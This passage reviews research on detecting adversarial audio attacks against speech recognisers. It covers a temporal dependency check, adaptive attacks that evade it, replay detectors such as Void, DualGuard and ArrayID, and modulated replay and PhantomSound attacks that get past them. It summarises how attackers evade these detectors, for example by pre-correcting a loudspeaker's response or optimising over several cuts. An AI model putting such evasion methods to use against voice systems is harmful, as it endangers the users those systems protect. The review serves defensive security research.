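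The check also detected all 25 CommanderSong recordings that the creators of that attack supplied. These songs can work through a loudspeaker, but Yang and colleagues describe running them through the Kaldi recogniser and mention no playback. The result is therefore evidence about digital attacks and doesn't show how well the check would detect the same songs played in a room.

Detecting all 25 recordings is a weaker result than it sounds, even for digital audio. The researchers counted any inconsistency between the two transcripts as a detection, a rule that would also flag their own genuine example because its transcripts differ at the word "raps". They tested no ordinary songs for comparison. Rounding the audio samples more coarsely also detected all 25 recordings, so they were probably easy to detect.

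Yang and colleagues left out the genetic attack on one-second commands because a single word has too little structure over time for the check to use. Many real applications depend on such commands, such as telephone menus that accept "yes" or "no". Short phrases are also hard to check. When the attacker's phrase was "hey google", the first half was transcribed as "he is", so the decision depended on just two words.

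### Newer recognisers and other attacks

Pizarro and colleagues later compared DistriBlock with the check on the same seven recognisers. The original result held up, with an average AUC against clean genuine speech of 0.95 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.96 for an attack that hides its perturbation beneath louder sounds. The average was 0.93 when the genuine speech had background noise, which nobody had tested before.

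The check's AUC for detecting the Carlini–Wagner attack ranged from 0.86 on an Italian recogniser to 0.99 on a Mandarin one. For one English recogniser, it fell from 0.97 to 0.91 when the researchers added a language model, which favours likely sequences of words. A language model can use later words to revise earlier ones, so it may make the beginning of a genuine transcript depend more on the end.

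With these AUCs, the check offers modest protection. Pizarro and colleagues chose thresholds meant to reject at most 1% of genuine speech, but on the test recordings the check rejected 3% on average and 9% for the Italian recogniser. Its average accuracy was 86.7% on an even mix of genuine and adversarial audio, so it must have missed about 24% of the attacks. None of those attacks was designed to evade the check.

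The check did much worse on untargeted attacks. The average AUC was 0.74 for projected gradient descent, 0.78 for the Kenansville attack, and 0.55 for the genetic attack, this time on full sentences. With thresholds set to catch at least half of these attacks where possible, the check rejected 52% of genuine speech.

Kenansville is unlike the other attacks because it removes sound instead of adding it. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, designed it for dissidents who want to escape automatic surveillance of telephone calls. It splits the audio into frequency components and discards the weakest ones, which people hardly miss but recognisers turn out to need. (The name comes from a recogniser that heard "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.)

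On Google's speech recognition service, the temporal dependency check had an AUC of 0.527 on 266 adversarial recordings and 534 genuine ones. This is barely better than guessing, although the attack was not designed to evade the check. The figure excludes the 20% of adversarial recordings for which the service returned no text. Including them would have made the result worse, because two empty transcripts match perfectly and the recordings would have looked genuine. An operator could easily handle these recordings separately by treating a blank transcript as a failure.

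The check probably gave this poor result because it measures consistency, not correctness. Kenansville damages the sound throughout a recording rather than tuning its changes to make the whole recording yield one chosen sentence, so the recogniser can make the same mistake at the start whether or not the rest follows. The same paper reports that altering a single speech sound often spoils the words after it. Errors that spread forwards leave the beginning of the transcript unchanged, and that is the only part the check compares.

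The gap between 0.527 and Pizarro and colleagues' 0.78 may come from the strength of the attack. In their attack, the speech was only 6 to 8 decibels above the distortion, and the recognisers got 41 to 74% of words wrong. A recogniser whose output is close to guesswork will probably transcribe the same speech differently when the recording is shorter. Differences between the recognisers may also have contributed.

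Missing an untargeted attack matters little for a voice assistant, but a great deal to anyone who searches transcripts for particular words.

### The first adaptive tests

Yang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on their own check. In one, they perturbed only the part of the recording before the cut. This succeeded for only 2% of recordings because the unchanged second half still added its own words to the transcript. For instance, an attack meant to produce "this is an adversarial example" produced "this is an adversarial losin ver" instead.

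In another experiment, the researchers attacked the two halves of the audio separately and then joined them. The speech recognizer transcribed the separate halves as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but it transcribed the joined audio as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift", which is mostly the original sentence. The researchers took this as a sign of how much temporal dependency matters in audio.

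In the strongest of the three attacks, the attacker looked for a single perturbation that gives the right transcript for both the whole recording and the shortened one. When the attacker and the defender both cut at one half, the AUC fell to 0.607. It returned to 0.957 when the defender cut at two thirds, and it was 0.889 when the defender chose a random cut between 20% and 80% of the recording.

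An attacker can respond by planning for several cuts at once. The paper's appendix gives these AUCs for word error:

| Cuts the attacker planned for | Defender cuts at 1/2 | Defender cuts at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.873 |

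The version with random cuts became less effective with each additional cut that the attacker planned for, and with five planned cuts it was no better than always cutting at one half. These results come from Yang and colleagues' own paper, and they don't support well its conclusion that the random version is robust in all cases.

### Why the failed attacks were a warning

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and got past all of them. The temporal dependency check was the only one for audio. Before running any experiments, they suspected a fault in the original test, because Yang and colleagues' attack had failed much of the time even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

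An attacker with no limit should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the original recording. A simple construction shows why. Let x be the original recording and y a genuine recording, of the same length, of someone saying the attacker's phrase. The attacker can choose

δ = y − x, so that x + δ = y

The recogniser then receives ordinary speech and outputs the attacker's phrase. The check accepts the recording as readily as any other genuine speech, so the AUC should be about 0.5. The attack isn't hidden, because anyone listening would hear the command, but it proves that a solution exists whatever cut the defender chooses. If an unlimited search doesn't find one, the search is inadequate, and its failure isn't evidence that the detector is strong.

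The last row of the table above supports the same conclusion. The attacker who practised on random cuts did worse than one who planned for a few fixed cuts, even though that practice should be good preparation for a defender who uses random cuts.

Tramèr and colleagues had two guesses about what had gone wrong. The attack used a single setting to weight both transcripts, but they expected one for each. They also knew that the original Carlini–Wagner software, which Carlini had helped write, was complicated and hard to debug. They couldn't confirm either guess because Yang and colleagues hadn't released their attack code.

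They then built their own version of the same attack and used it against the detector with random cuts. They kept the single setting, which was enough, and designed the attack for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording, hoping this would also cover cuts in between. It did, and every recording both produced the attacker's phrase and fooled the detector.

Because the attack could always succeed, the useful measure was how large the perturbation had to be. The median was 46 with the check in place and 41 without it, on a 16-bit scale with 65,536 possible values. That is an increase of 12%, or one decibel. (The paper doesn't say how many recordings it attacked.)

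Lowering the threshold enough to catch this attack would also flag all genuine speech. The attack counted as successful only when the two beginnings matched exactly at the planned cuts, which gives a suspicion score of zero. Random cuts add little protection because a perturbation that works at three well-spaced points also works between them, so the attacker doesn't need to guess the exact cut.

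One decibel is a very small increase in the perturbation an attacker needs. Yang and colleagues considered the check stronger than simple transformations such as coarser rounding and downsampling, because their adaptive attacks beat those transformations in 90 to 100% of attempts. But these attacks needed perturbations at −9 to −26 decibels relative to the speech, compared with about −36 decibels when there was no defence. In WaveGuard's tests, which used a different implementation, rounding and downsampling also forced the attacker to increase the perturbation by far more than one decibel. By this measure, the check is weaker than these transformations.

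### Attacks that preserve temporal dependency

Two other attacks from 2020 aimed to keep the beginning of the transcript consistent. In *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues limited the perturbation at each moment to a fixed share of the original signal, so that it is loud only where the speech is loud. In one of their examples, the whole recording was transcribed as "transfer to bob ten dollars" and the first half as "transfer to bob", which the check would accept.

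The AUC for word error was 0.524 when the audio was cut halfway through, and between 0.573 and 0.770 with four later cuts. Zhang and colleagues compare these with values of 0.930 to 0.955 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Those higher values are identical to the ones Yang and colleagues published for DeepSpeech, but the new attack targeted Wav2letter+, so the change of recogniser may explain part of the drop.

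Wav2letter+ is a convolutional network, so each letter depends on a limited stretch of sound around it. Removing the end of a recording should affect only the letters near the cut, so even an ordinary attack might produce a consistent beginning. But Zhang and colleagues report lower average error rates for their attack than for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which suggests that their method itself helps, though it is unclear how much. If cutting a recording affects only nearby letters in convolutional recognisers, the check would be a poor choice for them even without an adaptive attacker.

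Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, directly controlled the transcript's consistency. They report that the check detected their recordings much less often than those from earlier attacks, and that the perturbation remained negligible. Tramèr and colleagues' result is still the clearest of the three, because it measures how hard it is to evade the strongest version of the check.

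### Could a different comparison do better?

No variant of the check appears to have passed an adaptive test since then. DistriBlock, which outperformed the check on most recognisers, also failed its own adaptive test.

The original design ignores everything after the cut. Suppose an attack turns "please send the money to rob" into "please send the money to bob". If the cut is at one half, the transcript of the first half still matches the start of the full transcript, so the check misses the change. Tramèr and colleagues suggest transcribing both halves separately, joining the results and comparing them with the transcript of the whole. They leave testing this version to the reader.

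Transcribing both sides of the cut would at least test the end of the recording. It would probably also reject more genuine speech, because a cut through the middle of a word can spoil both transcripts. Yang and colleagues' attack offers some hope for this check, since two halves that worked separately stopped working when joined. But they never adjusted the recording after joining the halves. An attacker who did would only be adding one more transcript for the perturbation to get right, and handling three cuts at once had made the perturbation just one decibel louder.

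## How does a replay detector recognise a loudspeaker?

A physical attack has to be played through a loudspeaker, and a replay detector looks for the marks the loudspeaker leaves on the sound. Researchers mostly develop these detectors on ordinary recorded speech, and only some have tried them on adversarial audio. The best detectors have equal error rates (EERs) below 1% on familiar equipment. When the loudspeaker, microphone and room are all unfamiliar, recent detectors have had EERs of 12 to 21%.

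### What playback does to speech

Genuine speech travels from a mouth through one room to one microphone. Replayed speech has already passed through the attacker's microphone, and then goes through a loudspeaker and often a second room. If S(f) is the strength of the voice at frequency f, the recordings are roughly:

Genuine: Y(f) = R(f) × S(f)

Replayed: Y(f) = R(f) × L(f) × M(f) × S(f)

M is the effect of the attacker's original recording, L is the loudspeaker's response, and R is the path to the protected microphone, including the room. In *When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) argue that M hardly matters, because modern microphones and converters handle speech frequencies almost perfectly, and that most of the difference between live and replayed speech comes from L.

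A small loudspeaker can't move enough air to reproduce low frequencies well, so its output typically falls off steeply below about 500 hertz, where the pitch of most speaking voices lies. Its response is also uneven at higher frequencies, and its enclosure adds a faint hum at 20 to 60 hertz, lower than people can speak. Suppose a voice is twice as strong at 150 hertz as at 1,500, and the loudspeaker reproduces only 20% of the 150-hertz component but all of the other. The ratio between them drops from 2 to 0.4. Turning up the volume raises both components equally, so it doesn't restore the ratio.

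Loudspeakers also add frequencies that were not in the original sound. When a cheap loudspeaker plays a 300-hertz tone loudly, it also produces weaker tones at 600 and 900 hertz. This nonlinear distortion is worst in phones and small speakers, whose makers favour volume over fidelity, and mildest in expensive equipment.

The room where the attacker plays the recording adds its own echoes to those already recorded, though an attacker who records close to the victim's mouth captures few echoes from the first room. A genuine user speaking from across a room also produces echoes. A single microphone receives only the product Y, so a detector can mistake an unusual room for a loudspeaker.

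### How Void works

*Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) is a small detector for voice assistants that relies mainly on how a recording's power is distributed across frequencies. It uses a spectrogram to add up the power at each frequency over the whole recording. It then divides the result into segments about 108 hertz wide and keeps a running total of their power from the lowest frequency up. In one of the paper's examples, a live voice had 70% of its power below 1 kilohertz, while the same share of a phone loudspeaker's power extended up to about 4 kilohertz.

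An invented example with just four bands shows the difference in shape:

| Band | Genuine: share of power | Genuine: running total | Replayed: share of power | Replayed: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 15% | 85% | 25% | 55% |
| Third | 10% | 95% | 25% | 80% |
| Highest | 5% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

The total climbs in almost a straight line for replayed audio, but rises early and then flattens for genuine speech. Void measures this difference with two numbers, the curve's correlation with a straight line and the curvature of a quadratic fitted to it. Curvature separates the two kinds of audio much better. Over 400 live recordings and 400 replays through phone speakers, it averaged 48 for live voices and 10 for replays, with standard deviations of about 7. The correlation averaged 0.76 for live voices and 0.85 for replays, with standard deviations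 of 0.05 to 0.06, which left many live and replayed recordings with overlapping values.

Better loudspeakers don't produce the straight line, so Void also counts the peaks in the spectrum, records where they lie and fits a polynomial to the overall shape. Live voices tend to have more distinct peaks at low frequencies. The last group of features, linear prediction cepstral coefficients (LPCCs), describes the whole spectrum more generally and comes from the same vocal tract model that WaveGuard uses for re-synthesis.

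Ahmed and colleagues tested each group separately on ASVspoof 2017, a public collection of replayed speech:

| Features | Number | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Power in each segment up to about 5 kHz | 48 | 19.4% |
| Straightness and curvature | 2 | 30.9% |
| Peaks and polynomial | 10 | 21.5% |
| LPCCs | 12 | 23.0% |
| First three groups together | 60 | 18.8% |
| All four groups | 72 | 11.6% |

The paper reports 97 features in total, but the groups it describes add up to 72. The features with the clearest physical explanation give an EER of 18.8%, which falls to 11.6% only when the general-purpose LPCCs are added.

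A support vector machine with a curved decision boundary uses the features to decide whether the sound came from a loudspeaker. It had a lower EER than one with a straight boundary (15.8%) or two other types of classifier. Ahmed and colleagues apparently compared the classifiers on the same recordings they used to calculate the final EER of 11.6%, so that figure may be slightly too low.

### Void's two error rates

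Void's equal error rate was 0.3% on the dataset collected for it, which has 10,209 genuine commands from 120 people and 244,964 replays through 15 devices, mostly phones. The rate was 11.6% on ASVspoof 2017, which includes recordings made with studio monitors and other professional equipment. The ASVspoof test set also has 24 speakers absent from the training data.

The 0.3% is probably partly due to how the researchers built and split their collection. They divided the recordings into ten parts and don't describe separating them by speaker or loudspeaker, so replays of one command could be in both the training and test data. They also recorded all the genuine speech on two phone models but the replays on 12 different phones and laptops, so the detector could have partly relied on differences between microphones, as it could in AdvSV 2.0.

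Stricter tests with the same equipment gave higher error rates. When trained on 20 men and one loudspeaker, Void had an EER of 0.04% on other men with that loudspeaker, but 4.8% on women with two new loudspeakers. On ASVspoof 2017, it detected 95% of replays through one studio monitor and 81% through another. It also detected 96.2% of about 120,000 replays recorded around an office building, but that test included no new genuine speech, so it could not measure the false rejection rate.

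An EER also doesn't show the error rates at Void's actual threshold. The paper's precision and recall for ASVspoof 2017 match its reported accuracy of 84.3% only if the two columns are swapped. With that correction, Void missed about 16.5% of replays and rejected about 8% of genuine speech. For the researchers' own recordings, the reported figures imply a false rejection rate of about 4% or 15%, depending on whether the columns were swapped there too, and both rates are far above the 0.3% EER.

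Void's main advantage is that it needs only 0.035 seconds and 2 megabytes of memory per recording on a powerful server. Speech engineers told the researchers that a usable detector must add less than 0.1 seconds and have an EER of around 10% or lower. Void alone narrowly misses the EER target. Combined with a simple model based on MFCCs, which speech recognisers often compute anyway, it had an EER of 8.7% and took about 0.06 seconds.

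### The standard detectors

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions to detect fake speech meant to fool speaker verifiers. Its organisers call the detectors countermeasures. Two designs became standard baselines through the 2017 competition.

The organisers' baseline uses constant-Q cepstral coefficients (CQCCs). These resemble MFCCs but start from a transform that separates low frequencies more finely than high ones. Two Gaussian mixture models then describe how the coefficients vary, one for genuine and one for replayed speech. Each model adds up 512 bell curves:

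p(v) = Σ over j of [ wⱼ × N(v; μⱼ, Σⱼ) ]

Here v is the set of coefficients for one frame, wⱼ is the weight of curve j, and N is a bell curve with centre μⱼ and spread Σⱼ. The suspicion score is the average over all frames of

log p(v | replayed) − log p(v | genuine)

The model averages over frames and ignores their order, so it can detect a steady change in tone but not how an echo develops. Its equal error rate (EER) on ASVspoof 2017 was 23.0%.

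The light convolutional network (LCNN) works directly on the spectrogram. Its layers produce patterns in pairs and keep only the larger value at each point, which halves the data and discards weak responses. An LCNN was part of the winning entry, which had an EER of 6.7%. Its designers reported 7.4% for the LCNN alone, but Ahmed and colleagues got 12.7% when they rebuilt it with the same settings. They also rebuilt a network with a reported EER of 0% and got 23%, although the original had been trained on extra data. Differences of a few points between published detectors may therefore reflect details of training as much as design. The LCNN needs 304 megabytes and 0.27 seconds per recording.

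### What the competitions measure

The 2017 competition ranked entries by EER. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) introduced a cost measure that takes into account how the detector's errors affect the speaker verifier it protects. In the latest edition, whose results Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe, the main measure for detectors on their own is

cost = 1.90 × false rejection rate + miss rate

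The paper uses "miss rate" for the share of genuine speech rejected, whereas here it means the share of attacks accepted. A detector that rejects 5% of genuine speech and misses 20% of attacks has a cost of 0.295, while one that accepts everything has a cost of 1. The ranking uses each detector's lowest cost over all thresholds, so, like the EER, it doesn't show how a detector performs at a threshold fixed in advance.

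The entry with the lowest such cost produced scores from 0 to 1, with high values for genuine speech, but the competition's preset threshold was −log(1.90) = −0.64. Every recording scored above that, so the detector would have accepted every attack. Rescaling the scores with log(y / (1 − y)) fixes most of the problem. For example, it turns a score of 0.2 into −1.39, which is below the threshold.

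ASVspoof 5 is the largest edition, with almost 2,000 speakers and entries from 53 teams, but it has no replay task. Its attacks are synthetic and converted voices, some with adversarial changes. Four of the leading detectors had EERs of 3.3 to 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 and 6.9 to 26.6% on older collections of fake speech, but these figures don't measure how well the detectors recognise a loudspeaker.

### Which tests use real playback?

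The word "replay" covers quite different kinds of test data:

| Collection | Replayed speech |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2017 | Real, through 26 playback devices |
| ASVspoof 2019, physical-access task | Simulated rooms and loudspeakers |
| ReMASC | Real, recorded with four microphone arrays in four environments |
| ASVspoof 5 | None |
| EchoFake | Real, in 20 combinations of equipment, room and distance |

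Simulation lets researchers vary one factor at a time, but a detector can learn only the effects that the simulation includes. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) reports an EER of 5.1% on the simulated 2019 task. At the threshold it used, the detector missed 3% of replays and rejected 12% of genuine speech. Those results come from the development recordings, which researchers normally use for tuning, so they are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real playback.

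The best recent evidence comes from Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025), in *EchoFake*. They took genuine speech from Common Voice, cloned voices with speech synthesis software, and played half of each kind through real loudspeakers. Training used two playback devices, two phones as recorders, two rooms and two distances. The harder test used new equipment, a larger room, new speakers and new synthesis software. RawNet2 and AASIST, two of the detectors they trained, are networks that work on raw audio, and the third builds on wav2vec 2.0:

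| Detector | EER, known set-ups | EER, new set-ups | Replayed genuine speech missed, new set-ups | Replayed synthetic speech missed, new set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 4.0% | 21.1% | 34.1% | 23.6% |
| AASIST | 0.5% | 14.9% | 33.1% | 10.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.3% | 11.9% | 32.4% | 2.9% |

The overall EER makes replay detection look better than it is, because it includes synthetic speech, which the detectors recognise easily. Replayed genuine speech contains no traces of synthesis, so a detector can recognise it only from the effects of the loudspeaker and the second recording. All three detectors missed about a third of this replayed speech, and even the best wrongly rejected 12% of genuine speech at the same threshold.

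The near-perfect results on known set-ups may come partly from recognising the phones that recorded the replays. Volunteers made the genuine Common Voice recordings on their own devices, while every replay in the training data was recorded on one of two phones. Zhang and colleagues gave all recordings the same loudness adjustment and MP3 compression, which removes two other clues but leaves the differences between recording devices.

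The same three designs did much worse when trained on older collections of synthetic speech without replays. Their average EER on the harder EchoFake test was 48%, close to guessing.

### Compensating for the loudspeaker

If a detector relies on the loudspeaker's uneven response, an attacker can try to correct the sound before playing it. Ahmed and colleagues did this by hand with an equaliser, and Void still caught 86 to 89% of the altered replays. They thought distortion in the loudspeaker would make the correction difficult.

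Wang and colleagues, who studied the loudspeaker's effects in 2020, then showed that a systematic correction works far better. Their modulated replay measures the loudspeaker's response L(f) and applies its inverse in advance, so that

L(f) × 1/L(f) × S(f) = S(f)

In the earlier example, the attacker would make the 150-hertz component five times as strong, and the loudspeaker would then reduce it to its original level. The correction reduced the average squared difference between the replayed and genuine spectra by almost 90%.

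The researchers rebuilt eight existing detectors and tested them with six playback devices, from phones to a television. These are the detection rates for four of them, with the range over the six devices, and for DualGuard, the researchers' own defence:

| Detector | Ordinary replay | Modulated replay |
|---|---|---|
| CQCCs | 90–96% | 2–8% |
| MFCCs | 89–93% | 16–30% |
| Hum and other very low frequencies | 97–99% | 5–8% |
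| Wavelet features, which keep some timing | 87–100% | 36–59% |
| DualGuard | 89–91% | 98–100% |

The eight detectors did not include Void, but one of them used LPCCs and caught only 8 to 19% of modulated replays. An attack that targets the loudspeaker's response can therefore defeat many detectors, even if the attacker does not know which one is in use.

### DualGuard's two checks

DualGuard exploits the fact that the correction restores the strength of each frequency but not its exact timing. The small timing errors that remain produce ringing, a fast ripple on the waveform. DualGuard counts local extremes, which are samples higher or lower than all their neighbours within r steps. Take two short invented waveforms:

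- Smooth: 1, 3, 5, 7, 6, 4, 2
- With ripple: 1, 4, 3, 7, 5, 6, 2

With r = 1, only one of the five inner samples in the smooth waveform (the 7) is an extreme, but all five inner samples in the other waveform are extremes. With r = 3, the 7 is the highest sample in both, so a wide window hides the difference. DualGuard calculates the share of samples that are extremes for each r from 1 to 20 and gives these 20 numbers to a support vector machine.

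The second check catches ordinary replay. It computes a running total of power, as Void does, and averages the values. In the four-band example, this average is 0.875 for the genuine recording and 0.66 for the replayed one. DualGuard flags anything below 0.817, a threshold the researchers chose to minimise errors on their own recordings. Its accuracy was 87% on ASVspoof 2017 and 84% on ASVspoof 2019.

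Wang and colleagues offer a proof that every replay leaves either ringing or a distorted spectrum, but a ripple can be too faint to detect in practice. Their default recorder took 96,000 samples per second, and overall accuracy fell to about 85% with a phone that took 44,100. Many speech systems use only 16,000, which would probably remove much of the ripple. Background noise 40 decibels below the speech lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, and many homes are noisier than that.

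Genuine speech has to pass both checks, so their false rejections can add up. The paper reports a false rejection rate below 8% for the first check and below 5% for the second. Together they could reject up to 13% of genuine speech, but the paper gives no combined figure. DualGuard is fast enough for a small device, taking 5.5 milliseconds to process 32 milliseconds of sound.

### What a microphone array adds

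Most smart speakers have several microphones, and a detector can compare what each one receives. According to *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025), most replay detectors still use only one channel, partly because little suitable data exists.

ArrayID, first presented in 2022, uses the small differences between microphones arranged in a circle. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, model the sound yₖ at microphone k, a distance dₖ from the source, as

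log yₖ = log(C × s) − α × dₖ

Here s is the sound leaving the source, C is a constant and α is the rate at which air absorbs the sound. The first term is the same for every microphone, so it disappears when the detector takes the standard deviation across the array:

F = α × (standard deviation of the distances)

With six microphones on a circle with a radius of 5 centimetres, this spread of distances hardly changes as a talker moves around the room, because some microphones get closer as others get farther away. With only two microphones, the spread varies between 0 and about 7 centimetres depending on the direction of the sound.

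The formula explains why F is stable but not why it should differ between a person and a loudspeaker. Air absorbs a given frequency equally whatever produced it, and absorbs almost nothing over 10 centimetres. A better explanation, which Meng and colleagues mention later, is that a mouth and a loudspeaker each send out sound in their own pattern, rather than from a single point, so the microphones receive slightly different mixtures. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) uses this directional evidence more explicitly, by mapping how much energy arrives from each direction and classifying the map with a network of only about 6,000 parameters.

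ArrayID calculates F for frequencies up to 5 kilohertz, averages it over time, and adds features of the spectrum like those in Void. A small neural network then classifies the recording as genuine or replayed. Meng and colleagues tested ArrayID on 32,780 recordings from 20 people and 14 playback devices. They made the genuine and replayed recordings with the same microphone boards and from the same positions, which avoids the clue that Void's collection may contain.

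| Detector | Accuracy, own recordings | Accuracy, ReMASC |
|---|---|---|
| ArrayID | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Void's features, one microphone | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| Earlier two-microphone method | 78.0% | 82.4% |

The array's advantage is clearest on ReMASC, which includes outdoor and in-car recordings. The array should also help against modulated replay, because correcting a loudspeaker's output for one microphone does not correct the differences between six microphones. ArrayID detected 100%, 92.7% and 97.3% of modulated replays from three devices, although the attacker in that test did not try to imitate the array fingerprint.

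ArrayID's accuracy on the researchers' own recordings fell from 99.8% to 93.0% for people absent from the training data, and to 74.5% for the worst of the 20 people. Adding genuine samples from a new user to the training data, without any replayed ones, may solve much of this. ArrayID then caught 99.7% of replays of that user's voice, but Meng and colleagues don't report how much genuine speech it rejected. Noise is a harder problem for a device that people use while cooking or watching television. After training in a quiet room, ArrayID was 98.8% accurate with 45 decibels of background noise and 86.3% with 65 decibels, roughly the level of a conversation.

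## Do replay detectors stop adversarial audio played aloud?

Replay detectors stop some adversarial audio played aloud. In the most direct test, the best of three detectors caught about 80% of adversarial recordings played through loudspeakers, but it also rejected 21% of genuine speech. Replay detectors do far worse when the attack arrives as a file, or when the loudspeaker only adds a short sound to a real person's speech.

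### The argument for reusing a replay detector

Perturbations differ from one attack to the next, but a physical attack always has to come out of a loudspeaker. If X′(f) is the strength of the adversarial recording at frequency f, the microphone receives roughly

Y(f) = R(f) × L(f) × X′(f)

A replay detector looks for the effects of the loudspeaker, which are much the same whatever audio is played. It can therefore be trained without adversarial examples, and an attack shouldn't get past it just because its algorithm is new.

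Using a replay detector to stop adversarial audio assumes that the attack arrives through the air, because audio submitted as a file carries no trace of a loudspeaker. It also assumes that genuine commands never come from loudspeakers, which isn't true of users who speak through another device. The detector also has to work at the attacker's distance and on the attacker's equipment.

In their 2024 survey, Xu and colleagues name liveness detection as a defence for the whole voice system. Their threat model includes the first assumption, because they assume a trusted platform with encrypted communication, where an attacker can't intercept the audio and replace it. That is reasonable for a smart speaker, but not for an online service that accepts uploaded recordings.

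The same survey describes voice systems that keep only the frequencies from 300 to 3,400 hertz and filter out echoes before recognition. This processing would remove a loudspeaker's hum and much of the low-frequency evidence of replay, so a replay detector would have to receive the sound before that step.

### Three detectors against one attack

*QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on speaker recognition that prepares its recordings on substitute systems, without sending anything to the target beforehand. When played from 1.5 metres away in a meeting room with a running air conditioner, the recordings got past the speaker check of Google Assistant in 60% of cases, Apple's Siri in 46% and the TMall Genie smart speaker in 70%.

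The researchers then ran three replay detectors (Void, LFCC-LCNN and LFCC-GMM) on the adversarial recordings and on genuine speech from the same experiments. The last two use linear-frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs), which resemble MFCCs but have evenly spaced frequency bands. LFCC-LCNN passes them to a light convolutional network, and LFCC-GMM passes them to Gaussian mixture models.

For the physical attacks, they combined three loudspeakers (a portable speaker, a smart speaker and a laptop) with three recording devices (two phones and a tablet). For the digital attacks, they gave the detectors the files directly. These are the averages:

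| Detector | Genuine speech rejected | Played attacks caught | Played attacks missed | Files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Void | 20.9% | 80.2% | 19.8% | 89.0% |
| LFCC-LCNN | 40.8% | 59.3% | 40.7% | 84.5% |
| LFCC-GMM | 38.2% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 75.0% |

Void clearly picked up something in the played recordings. The other two detectors picked up much less, and neither would be usable on a device that people talk to every day. LFCC-LCNN caught 59% of attacks while rejecting 41% of genuine speech, whereas flagging 41% of all recordings at random would catch 41% of attacks.

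The false rejection and miss rates are almost equal in every row, which suggests that the researchers set each threshold at the equal error point for these same recordings, although the paper doesn't say so. With a threshold fixed in advance, the two rates could differ much more.

All three detectors flagged adversarial files less often than genuine speech. Void, for example, flagged 11.0% of the adversarial files and 20.9% of the genuine recordings. The 2023 version of AdvSV found the same pattern with a one-class detector. Chen and colleagues attribute the high miss rates to the absence of loudspeaker traces. That is surely right, but genuine speech lacks those traces too, so their absence doesn't explain why the detectors flagged the files less often. Perhaps the adversarial files were made from cleaner recordings than the genuine speech.

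Even an imperfect detector could considerably reduce the number of successful physical attacks. If Void missed successful recordings as often as unsuccessful ones, the attack's success rate against Google Assistant would fall from 60% to 0.60 × 0.198, or about 12%. The rate would be 9% for Siri and 14% for TMall Genie. However, the paper doesn't report detection separately for successful attacks, and the louder or clearer recordings that fool an assistant might be easier or harder to detect.

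Void also offered a better trade-off than any of the seven simple transformations, such as smoothing and downsampling, that Chen and colleagues tested in the same paper. Void stopped four attacks in five while rejecting one user in five. Without any transformation, the speaker recogniser stopped only 10.4% of the adversarial files and recognised 97.2% of enrolled users. Downsampling the audio first stopped 88.6% of the files, but cut the share of users recognised to 44.8%. With average smoothing, the system still recognised 91.5% of users but stopped only 12.1% of attacks. These figures don't compare directly with Void's, because the transformations were tested on files and Void on played recordings.

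### Does the perturbation make playback harder to detect?

Void's EER was 11.6% on the ordinary replays of ASVspoof 2017, while both of its error rates were about 20% in Chen and colleagues' test of adversarial audio. They didn't play unmodified speech through the same nine combinations of devices, so it's unclear whether adversarial audio is harder to recognise as playback than an ordinary recording or whether the equipment caused the difference.

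The equipment could account for most of the difference. The EchoFake detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar equipment, and that audio had no adversarial perturbation. Chen and colleagues trained their detectors on ASVspoof's physical-access data, which in the 2019 edition consists of simulated playback, and tested them on real devices.

The 2023 AdvSV experiment did compare replayed speech with and without the adversarial perturbation. The perturbation made replayed speech slightly easier to detect, perhaps because it adds unnatural sound to a recording that already contains traces of the loudspeaker.

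Hidden voice commands seem to be even easier to detect. Void's developers reported that it caught 99.7% of 1,250 such commands played aloud. Hidden commands are noisy and spread their power over a wide range of frequencies, so the running total of their power across frequencies rises in a nearly straight line, which is the pattern Void uses to identify loudspeakers. The result is probably optimistic, because the developers made the commands from the collection of recordings they had used to train the detector.

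Together, these results support reusing replay detectors against adversarial audio played aloud, because a perturbation doesn't seem to hide the signs of loudspeaker playback unless the attacker designs it to. The main difficulty is unfamiliar equipment, which replay detectors already struggle with.

More recent work gives less direct evidence. AdvSV 2.0 consists mostly of replayed adversarial audio, but Wang and colleagues didn't test a standard replay detector on it.

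### When a real person is speaking too

Replay detectors are designed on the assumption that a recording comes from either a person or a loudspeaker, not both. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses both. The user speaks a real command while a hidden loudspeaker plays a short sound that changes how the recogniser transcribes the command.

The researchers tested three detectors on these mixtures: Void, the CQCC baseline and a light convolutional network. For comparison, they also played complete adversarial recordings from the Carlini–Wagner attack and from Devil's Whisper, which targets commercial speech recognisers. They recorded everything on the same smartphone.

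| Sound that the detectors received | Miss rate, Void | Miss rate, other two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Complete adversarial recording from a loudspeaker | under 15% | about 40% |
| Real speech with a short sound from a loudspeaker | 95–100% | 95–100% |

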